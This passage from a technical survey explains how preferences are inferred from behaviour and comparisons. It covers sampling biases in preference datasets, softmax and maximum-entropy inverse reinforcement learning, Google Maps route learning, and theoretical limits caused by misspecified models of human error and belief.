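The same problem affects conversations with assistants. In PRISM, participants sometimes talked about whatever they liked, and sometimes about their values or a controversial subject. One model ranked high for controversial conversations but not for free ones, and another did the reverse. In HUMAINE, where people chose their own topic, 72 per cent of conversations sought information and only about 11 per cent sought personal advice. Participants declared a tie 65 per cent of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, compared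 with 10 per cent when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary chats seldom bring out these qualities. If the second explanation is right, collecting more chats of the same kind would mostly produce more ties.

### Choices that people didn't have

People can only act on a value if they have an option that serves it. A client who never goes out in the evening may like staying in, or may have nobody to help her down the stairs. Five years of recordings would show the same quiet evenings in either case. The gap between what people do and what they value is likely to be largest for those with little money, poor health or strict employers, so a system that assumes their behaviour shows what they want may conclude that they want less than other people.

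A change in the options can help separate the two explanations. If the company starts offering evening visits and the client goes out twice a week, she wasn't staying in by preference. If she still stays in, she may prefer it, or something else may be stopping her, so it is worth asking her.

Researchers can restrict people's options too. The Moral Machine made visitors choose between victims, with no way to say that a car should ignore their gender or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put similar questions to 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, and gave about half of them a third option of treating both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent would save the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

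In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers object that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. A later version with more neutral wording reduced support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, though it also used a different pool of participants. Still, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender.

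After making their choices in the Moral Machine, some 585,000 users saw a slider for each factor, which they could move to the midpoint to show that the factor shouldn't matter. Most still favoured saving the young, whereas about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left them. It therefore remains unclear how people want a car to treat age.

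The two teams' results agree about social status. Visitors' forced choices favoured people of higher status, such as executives over homeless people, but most people rejected this preference when they could choose equality. A system that learned only from the forced choices would have learned a prejudice that the people it learned from reject.

### What to publish about a sample

Some developers have published details of the people who rate their models' answers. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) states that all participants lived in Britain and spoke English as their first language, and that 81 per cent were white. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that its raters may not reflect its users, and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Ziems and colleagues recommend datasheets and data statements, which are standard documents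 that record where a dataset came from and who produced it.

A table of ages and ethnicities is not enough, because it omits refusals, exclusions and situations. Bigman and Gray report that they dropped 647 people for failing attention checks, more than a fifth of their main sample, and that they recruited fewer older Americans than planned. A reader can use this to judge who might be missing. The care company could publish something like this:

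| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended population | All current clients, half of them over 60 |
| Invitations | Under 60: 1,000 invited, 800 agreed. Over 60: 800 invited, 200 agreed |
| Follow-up of refusers | 300 of the 600 older refusers answered one question, and 20 per cent supported the rule |
| Languages | English and Polish, with nobody who speaks neither |
| Activity | Each person counts once, however many hours they recorded |
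| Situations | 30,000 days with 27 falls, in 6 of which the person asked others not to call anyone |
| Missing options | 110 people had no relative to phone |
| Result by group | 70 per cent support under 60 and 40 per cent over 60 |
| Overall result | 64 per cent unweighted, 55 per cent weighted, effective sample 640 |
| Known gap | True support is probably below half, because older people who refused the camera were more opposed |

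## Inferring what people want from what they do

Suppose a driver can get to work by a main road or by a quieter, slower road. When the quiet road takes 5 minutes longer, the driver chooses it on 73 of 100 days. Roadworks then increase the difference to 10 minutes, and the driver chooses the quiet road on 27 of the next 100 days. The designer of a navigation app wants to know how many minutes of delay the quiet is worth to this driver.

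The designer can't assume that the driver always picks the better road, because the driver used both roads at both delays. The usual alternative is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / [sum over every b of exp(Q(s, b)/σ)]

Here s is the state, a is the action whose probability we want, and b stands for each available action in turn, including a. Q(s, a) is how much the person values taking action a in state s, counting everything that follows from it. exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the noise level σ (sigma) is close to zero, the person almost always chooses the action they value most, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random.

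With only two roads, the rule simplifies to a statement about the difference between them:

log[P(quiet)/P(main)] = [Q(quiet) − Q(main)]/σ

Let the main road score zero, let quiet add q points, and let each extra minute cost m points. Researchers usually fix σ at 1. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, and that of 27/73 is about −1, so:

q − 5m = 1

q − 10m = −1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5m = 2, so each extra minute takes away 0.4 points and quiet adds 3. Quiet is therefore worth 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 minutes to this driver, who should choose each road about equally often when the quiet one takes that much longer. With 100 days at each delay, chance could move the estimate by about 0.8 minutes either way.

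### Why one delay is not enough

If the designer had only the records from before the roadworks, they would have one equation with two unknowns. All of these answers fit it equally well:

| Cost of a minute (m) | Value of quiet (q) | Minutes that quiet is worth | Predicted quiet days in 100 at 5 minutes | Predicted quiet days in 100 at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 73 | 73 |
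| 0.1 | 1.5 | 15 | 73 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 7.5 | 73 | 27 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 73 | 2 |

With a thousand more days at the same delay, the designer could estimate the 73 per cent more precisely but couldn't rule out any of these rows. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of such data could single out one reward function. The roadworks solved the problem by changing the delay. If they had also made the quiet road noisier, they would have been less helpful, because the designer couldn't have told which change had put the driver off.

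Even both delays together don't determine q and m completely, because the designer chose the noise level. With σ set to 2, the same records would give a quiet value of 6 and a minute cost of 0.8, but quiet would still be worth 7.5 minutes. The ratio therefore describes the driver, whereas the 3 and the 0.4 depend partly on the choice of σ. Another driver whose quiet value came out at 6 might care more about quiet or just choose more consistently.

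### Adjusting the weights until the predictions match

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but a real route has dozens of features and there are thousands of possible routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that handles this by repeated guessing:

1. Describe each option by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns.
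2. Guess a weight for each feature.
3. Use the softmax rule to predict how often the person would choose each option.
4. Add up the features of the predicted choices and compare them with those of the recorded choices.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and go back to step 3.

For whole routes, the prediction in step 3 is:

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route))/Z

The list f(route) contains the route's feature counts, and θ (theta) contains the weights. The dot means multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results, which gives the route's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

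The adjustment in step 5 follows the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes the recorded choices more probable. It has a simple form:

gradient for feature k = observed count of k − predicted count of k

new weight of k = old weight of k + step size × gradient for k

The predicted count is the average over all routes, with each route counted in proportion to its probability. If the recorded drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up.

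The commuter's 200 days show how this works. The driver took the quiet road on 100 of them and spent 635 extra minutes on it (73 × 5 + 27 × 10). Entering minutes as negative numbers lets their weight be a positive cost. With both weights at zero and a step size of 0.0005, the method proceeds like this:

| | Value of quiet | Cost of a minute | Predicted quiet days | Predicted extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
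| First guess | 0 | 0 | 100 | 750 |
| After one adjustment | 0 | 0.058 | 79 | 574 |
| After two adjustments | 0.011 | 0.027 | 90 | 669 |
| After a few thousand | 3 | 0.4 | 100 | 634 |

The first guess predicts 115 minutes too many, so the method raises the penalty per minute by 0.0005 × 115. This increase is too large and leads to a prediction of too few quiet days, so the next adjustment lowers the penalty and gives quiet some value. A computer reaches the last row in a fraction of a second. The one-minute difference between that row and the record comes from rounding the weights.

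The method is named for entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. When different ways of assigning probabilities to routes would all reproduce the observed feature counts, the method selects the most even one, because any other would imply a preference that the counts don't support. For example, two routes with identical features always get the same probability.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, then once the counts match, the predicted behaviour scores exactly as well as the driver's own, whatever the driver's true weights are. A system can therefore perform as well as the people it learned from, in the same situations, even with the wrong weights. This guarantee can fail if the list leaves out something the driver cares about. If the driver likes the quiet road because it passes a bakery, and bakeries aren't on the list, the method will attribute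 the preference to quiet.

### From single choices to whole routes

At each junction, the value of a turn depends on everything the driver could do afterwards. A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and works back through the map, adding up exp(reward) for all the ways of finishing the trip from each point. A turn's probability is its share of the total at that junction. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to add up how often the predicted driver uses each stretch of road, which gives the predicted feature counts for step 4.

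Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them begin by crossing the same bridge. The method gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will take the bridge. Some other methods score a turn only by the best route that follows it. They would predict that half the drivers take the bridge, and that the route avoiding it gets twice as many drivers as either of the others, even though it is no better.

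Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw in those methods, and they are right when the routes are clearly different. But if the two bridge routes differ by only one side street, most drivers would see them as a single option, and one half would be the better prediction. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections transport researchers have developed for overlapping routes. The softmax rule doesn't make such corrections by itself, so someone has to decide what counts as a separate option.

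Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, covering the types of road, their speeds and numbers of lanes, and the turns. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points:

| Prediction | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
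|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judging by the roads' speeds | 72% | 43% |
| Route with the highest learned reward | 79% | 53% |

The gain is modest, because taxi drivers mostly want to get there quickly and a simple rule already predicts that. The learned weights are also readable. Ziebart and colleagues converted them into seconds and found, for example, that each additional stretch of road, however short, counted the same as an extra 1.4 seconds of driving. A driver could say whether such a figure seems right.

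### How economists reached the same rule

Economists had already developed nearly the same mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. The survey shows that both fields use the softmax rule and that the gradient is again the difference between observed and predicted features.

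The two fields explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that researchers can't see everything that affects the choice. On some of the 27 days when the commuter took the main road despite the short delay, they may have been late or needed petrol. If these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the visible choices follow the softmax rule exactly. Machine-learning researchers assume that the person behaves as if they got a small bonus for varying their choices.

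Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching noise levels, both versions predict the same probability for every action in every state. No record of states and actions, however long, can therefore distinguish them. But the difference matters to the app. Recommending the quiet road every day would be fine if the variation meant nothing, but if the driver had good reasons for taking the main road on those 27 days, it would be a mistake on all 27. A designer has to use evidence from outside the record to choose between such explanations.

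Economists infer preferences mainly to predict what people would do under policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had hardly changed, so past behaviour gave little evidence of what lowering it would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated how the same people would respond to different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would together leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a prediction is reliable only if the inferred preferences are accurate, and it can't be fully tested against the records used to estimate them.

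### Learning from comparisons

To train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers from an AI assistant, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry rule, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A))/[exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards the model gives the two answers. The formula is the softmax rule with two options and a noise level of 1. If people prefer answer A in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's reward should be about 1 point higher than B's, just as the quiet road scored 1 point more than the main road at the shorter delay. Training adjusts the model until its rewards make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

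Asking people to compare options can reveal preferences that their ordinary behaviour doesn't. A patient who always books doctor A never shows whether they would rather see B or C, which the assistant will need to know if A retires. A researcher can ask the patient directly, but the patient gives up nothing by answering, whereas the commuter actually spent the extra minutes.

### Rewards that fit perfectly and still mislead

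A reward function that fits behaviour perfectly always exists, because the observed habits can be rewritten as rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that one can do this by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. If someone turns left at a junction 90 per cent of the time, turning left gets log 0.9, or −0.1, and turning right gets log 0.1, or −2.3. These rewards reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, without indicating where the person was going or why.

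A learned reward function can fit all past behaviour and still fail when the situation changes. Suppose a navigation app learns a reward function that gives 10 points for taking the slip road to the ring road and takes 10 away for leaving the ring road. Every driver who joins the ring road eventually leaves it, so the points cancel out and the app's predictions are the same as without them. Then the council redirects the slip road through an industrial estate. Drivers who take it still earn 10 points but never reach the ring road, so they keep the points. The app would start sending people through the estate.

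One remedy is to fix the value of one action in every state in advance, as the commuter example did by giving the main road a score of zero. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues assume that stopping is worth nothing and measure the value of each further episode against that. This seems natural for a reader who can close the app. In a sequence of choices, though, a wrong assumption about the fixed value can distort the other rewards and the predictions about new situations, even though the model still fits existing behaviour perfectly.

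Inferring what people want is safer after observing them in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine their rewards up to a constant, as long as the rest of the behavioural model is correct. A designer who can't run experiments can look for changes that have already happened, such as a closed bridge, a new bus line or a price rise.

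### Google Maps

According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is a route-finding system for Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues describe it in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They trained it on 110 million trips and gave it 360 million adjustable parameters, one for nearly every stretch of road. They had it learn rewards instead of copying drivers because a reward for each stretch works for any destination. Google can calculate the rewards once, store them, and use an ordinary search to find the best route for each request.

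Barnes and colleagues report a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in "route quality", which is how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the person took. They compare their results with an existing method that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in some regions.

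An exact match is hard to achieve because the average car trip covers about 100 stretches of road and a single difference counts as a failure. The overlap between the recommended and actual routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69 to 72 per cent worldwide. Either improvement is useful because people make so many trips with the app.

It is weaker evidence that the system learned what drivers value. Many of its parameters seem to encode facts about roads. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the system gave that stretch a large positive reward. This corrected the recommendations, but the reward made up for an error in the map rather than reflecting a preference for that stretch. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch as open although flexible posts blocked it, and the system gave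 that stretch a large negative reward.

The results in nine test cities suggest how much of the improvement depends on such local adjustments:

| Method | Car trips matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Rewards learned from general features, such as road type and travel time | 46.3% |
| The same, with a separate adjustment for each stretch of road | 50.3% |

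Just over half of the gain came from the separate adjustments. Some of these may represent real preferences, such as a liking for a pretty street, but a street's adjustment doesn't show the reason for it. The adjustments also can't help with a street that didn't exist during training.

The choice of trips makes the results harder to interpret too. People made all the recorded trips with navigation switched on, so some were probably following the app's earlier advice. A system that matches those trips is partly predicting that advice. Barnes and colleagues also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, to improve the quality of the data. This makes sense for an app that helps people get somewhere, but it may have removed trips that people took for pleasure.

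Models trained in one region did worse in others, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences. Differences between roads, traffic and maps could produce the same result. The system doesn't learn separate weights for each person, so a cautious driver and a hurried one get the same recommendation for the same trip. The researchers suggest personalisation as future work and acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences.

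Tran and colleagues write in their review that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences". A reward that reproduces current behaviour may not predict the effects of a toll or a road closure, they note, and studies of route choice have rarely tested this with real changes. Google would be well placed to run such tests, because there are bridge closures somewhere every week. If the system predicted drivers' detours better than the hand-tuned penalties did, this would be much stronger evidence that it had learned what drivers care about.

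### Learning named values and their weights

Google's parameters are attached to stretches of road, so a driver couldn't read them and object to them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, tries to learn rewards that people could read. It starts from a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and learns what each one means in practice, then how much each person cares about it.

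Their running example has two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because it is short but congested. The motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are:

city centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

This person should take the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city centre route is more efficient, because the motorway's sustainability gain is large enough to make up for the lost time. Knowing only which route is better on each value would not settle the choice, so a system has to learn how much better it is.

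To learn what a value means, the method uses pairs of routes with a graded judgment of how much better one is. People could provide these judgments by rating each route. Ratings of 4 and 3 for sustainability, for example, become a score of exp(4)/[exp(4) + exp(3)], or 0.73, in favour of the better route. The researchers then fit a reward function for that value with the Bradley-Terry rule. Once every value has a reward function, they apply maximum-entropy IRL to a person's behaviour to estimate only the weights on the values. For a driver with three values, they have to estimate three numbers instead of 360 million.

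Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, whose true weights they knew. One simulation had firefighters in a burning high-rise, who had to balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the risk). Another had drivers in part of Shanghai's road network, who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. These are four of the 16 cases:

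| Simulated person | Values, in order | True weights | Learned weights | Correct predictions of which of two options they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Professionalism, proximity | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99% |
| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |
| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
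| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |

The method recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It also reproduced every driver's routes exactly, but got some drivers' weights badly wrong. The driver in the last row places no weight on sustainability, yet the method inferred a weight of 0.15 and underestimated the weight on efficiency by about a third. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route. To tell them apart, the designer would need trips on which the faster road used more fuel. More of the same trips would not help, as with the commuter's single delay.

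These conditions are close to ideal for the method. The simulated people acted on a weighted sum of the listed values, and the firefighters also followed the softmax rule that the method assumes. The researchers gave the algorithm each person's exact policy, which a designer working with real people would have to estimate from a limited number of trips. They have tried a related method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of actions.

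The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. This may hold for "travel time", but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. Two people who define fairness differently could appear to disagree about how much it matters when they actually disagree about what it is. The method also assumes that people's needs and other goals affect their choices only when their values don't favour one option over another. If a driver takes the cheapest route because they are short of money, the method could easily attribute the choice to concern for the environment.

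Named weights at least give people a chance to correct such mistakes. The driver in the last row could look at the result and say they have never cared about fuel. Their routes couldn't have revealed the error, because the system had already predicted all of them correctly.

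## Testing assumptions about human error and belief

The estimate that quiet is worth 7.5 minutes to the commuter assumes that the driver knows how long both roads take. Suppose instead that the driver once sat in a terrible jam on the main road, and has believed ever since that it takes 5 minutes longer than it does. Before the roadworks, the driver thought the two roads took the same time, although the quiet one took 5 minutes longer. During the roadworks, the driver thought the difference was 5 minutes when it was 10. The same record, 73 quiet days in 100 and then 27, now gives different equations:

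q − 0m = 1

q − 5m = −1

Each extra minute still takes away 0.4 points, but quiet adds only 1 point instead of 3, so it is worth a delay of 2.5 minutes. An app that assumed the driver's beliefs were correct would recommend the quiet road for delays of up to 7.5 minutes, and would often add more travel time than the quiet was worth to the driver.

The driver's choices also fit a much stranger assumption, that the driver tends to choose whichever road they value less. This reverses the softmax rule, so the equations become q − 5m = −1 and q − 10m = 1. Their solution implies that the driver dislikes quiet and enjoys every extra minute of driving.

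| Assumption about the driver | Value of quiet (q) | Cost of a minute (m) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both times and tends to choose the better road | 3 | 0.4 | Quiet is worth 7.5 minutes |
| Overestimates the main road by 5 minutes | 1 | 0.4 | Quiet is worth 2.5 minutes |
| Tends to choose the worse road | −3 | −0.4 | The driver dislikes quiet and likes delay |

All three rows fit the 200 days equally well. Testing a third delay wouldn't tell them apart, because at 15 minutes they all predict about 5 quiet days in 100. At most one row can be right, and a designer who picks a wrong one has a misspecified behavioural model, one that doesn't match how the person acts.

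### What behaviour can't reveal

Even a correct behavioural model leaves some differences between reward functions invisible. The best-known kind is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi) gives each situation an arbitrary number. γ (gamma) is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward is worth now if it comes one step later. At a rate of 0.9, 10 points on the next step are worth 9 now. Each step adds the number for the situation the person reaches and subtracts the number for the one they leave. Along any route these amounts cancel, except for the number of the starting point, which the person can't change. No choice becomes better or worse, so behaviour stays the same. The navigation app that gave 10 points for joining the ring road and took away 10 for leaving it had learned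 a reward function of this kind.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe one other change in reward that doesn't show in the behaviour of people who follow the softmax rule. If an action can lead to several outcomes, reward can move from one outcome to another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. If the designer doesn't know the noise level, behaviour doesn't reveal the overall scale of the rewards either.

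Two reward functions that differ only in these ambiguities rank every possible policy in the same order, so a system can safely use either. But this holds only while the discount rate and the consequences of each action are what the designer assumed.

### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the facts, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the driver who likes delays. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. In their thought experiment, an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out the planner and reward function. Any reward function is possible, because there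 is always a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Running any correct pair produces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs need only a few lines more than the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. In another, the person gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do. In a third, they lose a point for it and always seek the loss.
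3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
4. Take the true pair, reverse every reward, and reverse the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. Simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which operations like reversing a reward are short. Simplicity still can't identify the true pair if it takes into account a program's running time as well as its length.

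They also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is open to doubt, because the shortest program for someone's behaviour might work by representing their actual goals and reasoning, which would make the true pair about as simple as the absurd ones. Even then, the true pair would only tie with the others, including the reversed pair.

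Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. With plenty of data, a few modest assumptions of this kind may be enough to infer the rest. For instance, assuming that most drivers dislike delay rules out the third row of the table, but it doesn't help a designer choose between 7.5 minutes and 2.5. The absurd explanations that make the theorem striking are the easiest to rule out, and a designer will spend far more effort on ordinary ones, such as a mistaken belief about traffic.

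Evidence about how a person decides can help distinguish between aims that would lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that only four tens would beat, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have four tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Her call fits either aim, but she would be calculating odds in the first case and watching Bob's face in the second.

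### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a behavioural model are tolerable. An error of any size in the noise level is harmless because it only changes the scale of the rewards.

The discount rate is a different matter. Suppose someone can go straight home after work, which is worth 0, or stop at the gym first. The gym takes away 1 point in effort, but makes the evening afterwards 2 points better. The person's discount rate is 0.91 and the designer assumes 0.9. These three reward functions all give the gym the same total at the assumed rate:

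| Reward for the gym visit | Reward for the evening afterwards | Total at the assumed rate (0.9) | Total at the actual rate (0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 89 | −98 | 0.8 | −0.18 |
| 899 | −998 | 0.8 | −9.18 |

With a noise level of 1, each function predicts about 69 gym visits in 100 days, which is what the designer observes. A system that learned the second or third function, then planned with the actual rate, would tell the person to go straight home. The advice gets worse as the numbers get larger, so even with a smaller error in the rate, large enough numbers would make the advice just as bad. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard behavioural models, in any environment where actions have consequences, a system with any error in the discount rate is no longer guaranteed to learn roughly the right reward function.

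They prove the same for errors about what actions lead to. Suppose a person is on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these scores for leftward moves, nobody can tell from the person's behaviour which function is the right one. On a floor that isn't slippery, going right is better under the first function and going left is better under the second.

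These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward function is enough to break the guarantee. If the designer of the gym example only allowed rewards between −5 and 5, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate could change the total by at most 0.05, and the gym would still have the higher total. The commuter's false belief also had a limited effect, moving the estimate by exactly the driver's 5-minute error, because the designer let the reward depend only on quiet and minutes. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the failures, but the designer then has to be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

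### When better models of people give better inferences

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first show that for any record of continuous actions, such as how far someone turns a steering wheel, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. This person has to be biased at precisely the actions in the record, which is unlikely in practice.

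They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is limited by the error in the model:

average squared error in the reward numbers ≤ (2/c) × average prediction gap

The prediction gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and it is zero if the model predicts the person's choices perfectly. The constant c comes from the main condition, which Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Many kinds of behaviour satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails. They also assume that only one reward function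 fits the data best.

Their experiments support the idea in small settings. In grid worlds where 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction, simulated people underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards, while the system inferring their rewards assumed that they did neither. The inferred reward got worse as the simulated person became more biased, but small biases never caused sudden large errors.

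Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-perfect play could easily conclude that they were aiming somewhere other than the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gave the system models of behaviour that increasingly resembled this program. As the models improved, so did the system's estimate of where the landing pad was.

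In each of these experiments, the system had to infer just one number, such as the position of the pad, so there was little room for compensating errors like those in the gym example. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of up to 5, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.91, the formula of Hong and colleagues guarantees only that the prediction gap is at most about 22. For comparison, predicting 73 quiet days in 100 for a driver who takes 27 gives a gap of less than 0.5.

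Skalse and Abate object that most real records fit many reward functions equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave their main condition largely unexamined. They also object to measuring error by the difference between reward values, because two functions with tiny values can be very close and still have opposite signs. These are fair criticisms of Hong and colleagues' theorem as a guarantee, but the two sets of results mostly answer different questions. Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward function that could fit the records, while Hong and colleagues consider the average error when the choice of functions is narrow. A designer with a short list of features and sensible limits on their weights therefore has good reason to expect that a better model of people will help, though one who fits millions of free parameters has much less reason to expect this.

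The kind of error also matters. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared systems that were given a simulated person's type of irrationality with systems that always assumed the softmax rule. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. A system that assumes full foresight concludes that the nearer reward is almost as good. According to Hong and colleagues, this research also found that people with a known bias can reveal their rewards better than perfectly rational people do, because somebody who always picks the best option never shows how much better it is.

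### Changing what people know

Observing people in several environments can resolve some ambiguities, as the roadworks did for the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it can't resolve all of them if the person's irrationality is unknown, because some would remain even for an observer who knew what the person would do in every environment. For example, if the commuter's mistaken belief persists, the designer can vary the delay for years and never notice it.

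It helps more to vary what the driver knows. Suppose the app starts showing the actual time for both roads. If the driver knew the times already, nothing should change. If the driver was overestimating the main road, quiet days should fall sharply:

| Actual extra time on the quiet road | Quiet days in 100 if the driver already knew | Quiet days in 100 if the driver was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 73 | 27 |
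| 10 minutes | 27 | 5 |

This test assumes that the driver reads the times and believes them, which the designer can check by asking the driver. The test takes little effort, and the difference between 73 and 27 would be obvious within a few weeks.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Instead of guessing which biases people have, designers could let a system learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do this by observing the same person in many similar tasks, assuming that the person's biases stay the same while the rewards change. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge about the person.

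Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this. The system needs some starting point, such as tasks in which the designer already knows what the person wants, or an assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Tasks with a known goal are practical in a few areas. A designer could pay drivers to reach a destination as fast as possible, observe which roads they wrongly think are quick, and account for these mistaken beliefs when interpreting their ordinary trips. But people may make different mistakes when they are paid to hurry.

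### People who are still finding out what they like

Most methods assume that a person's policy stays the same throughout the record. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and their early choices show curiosity more than taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning.

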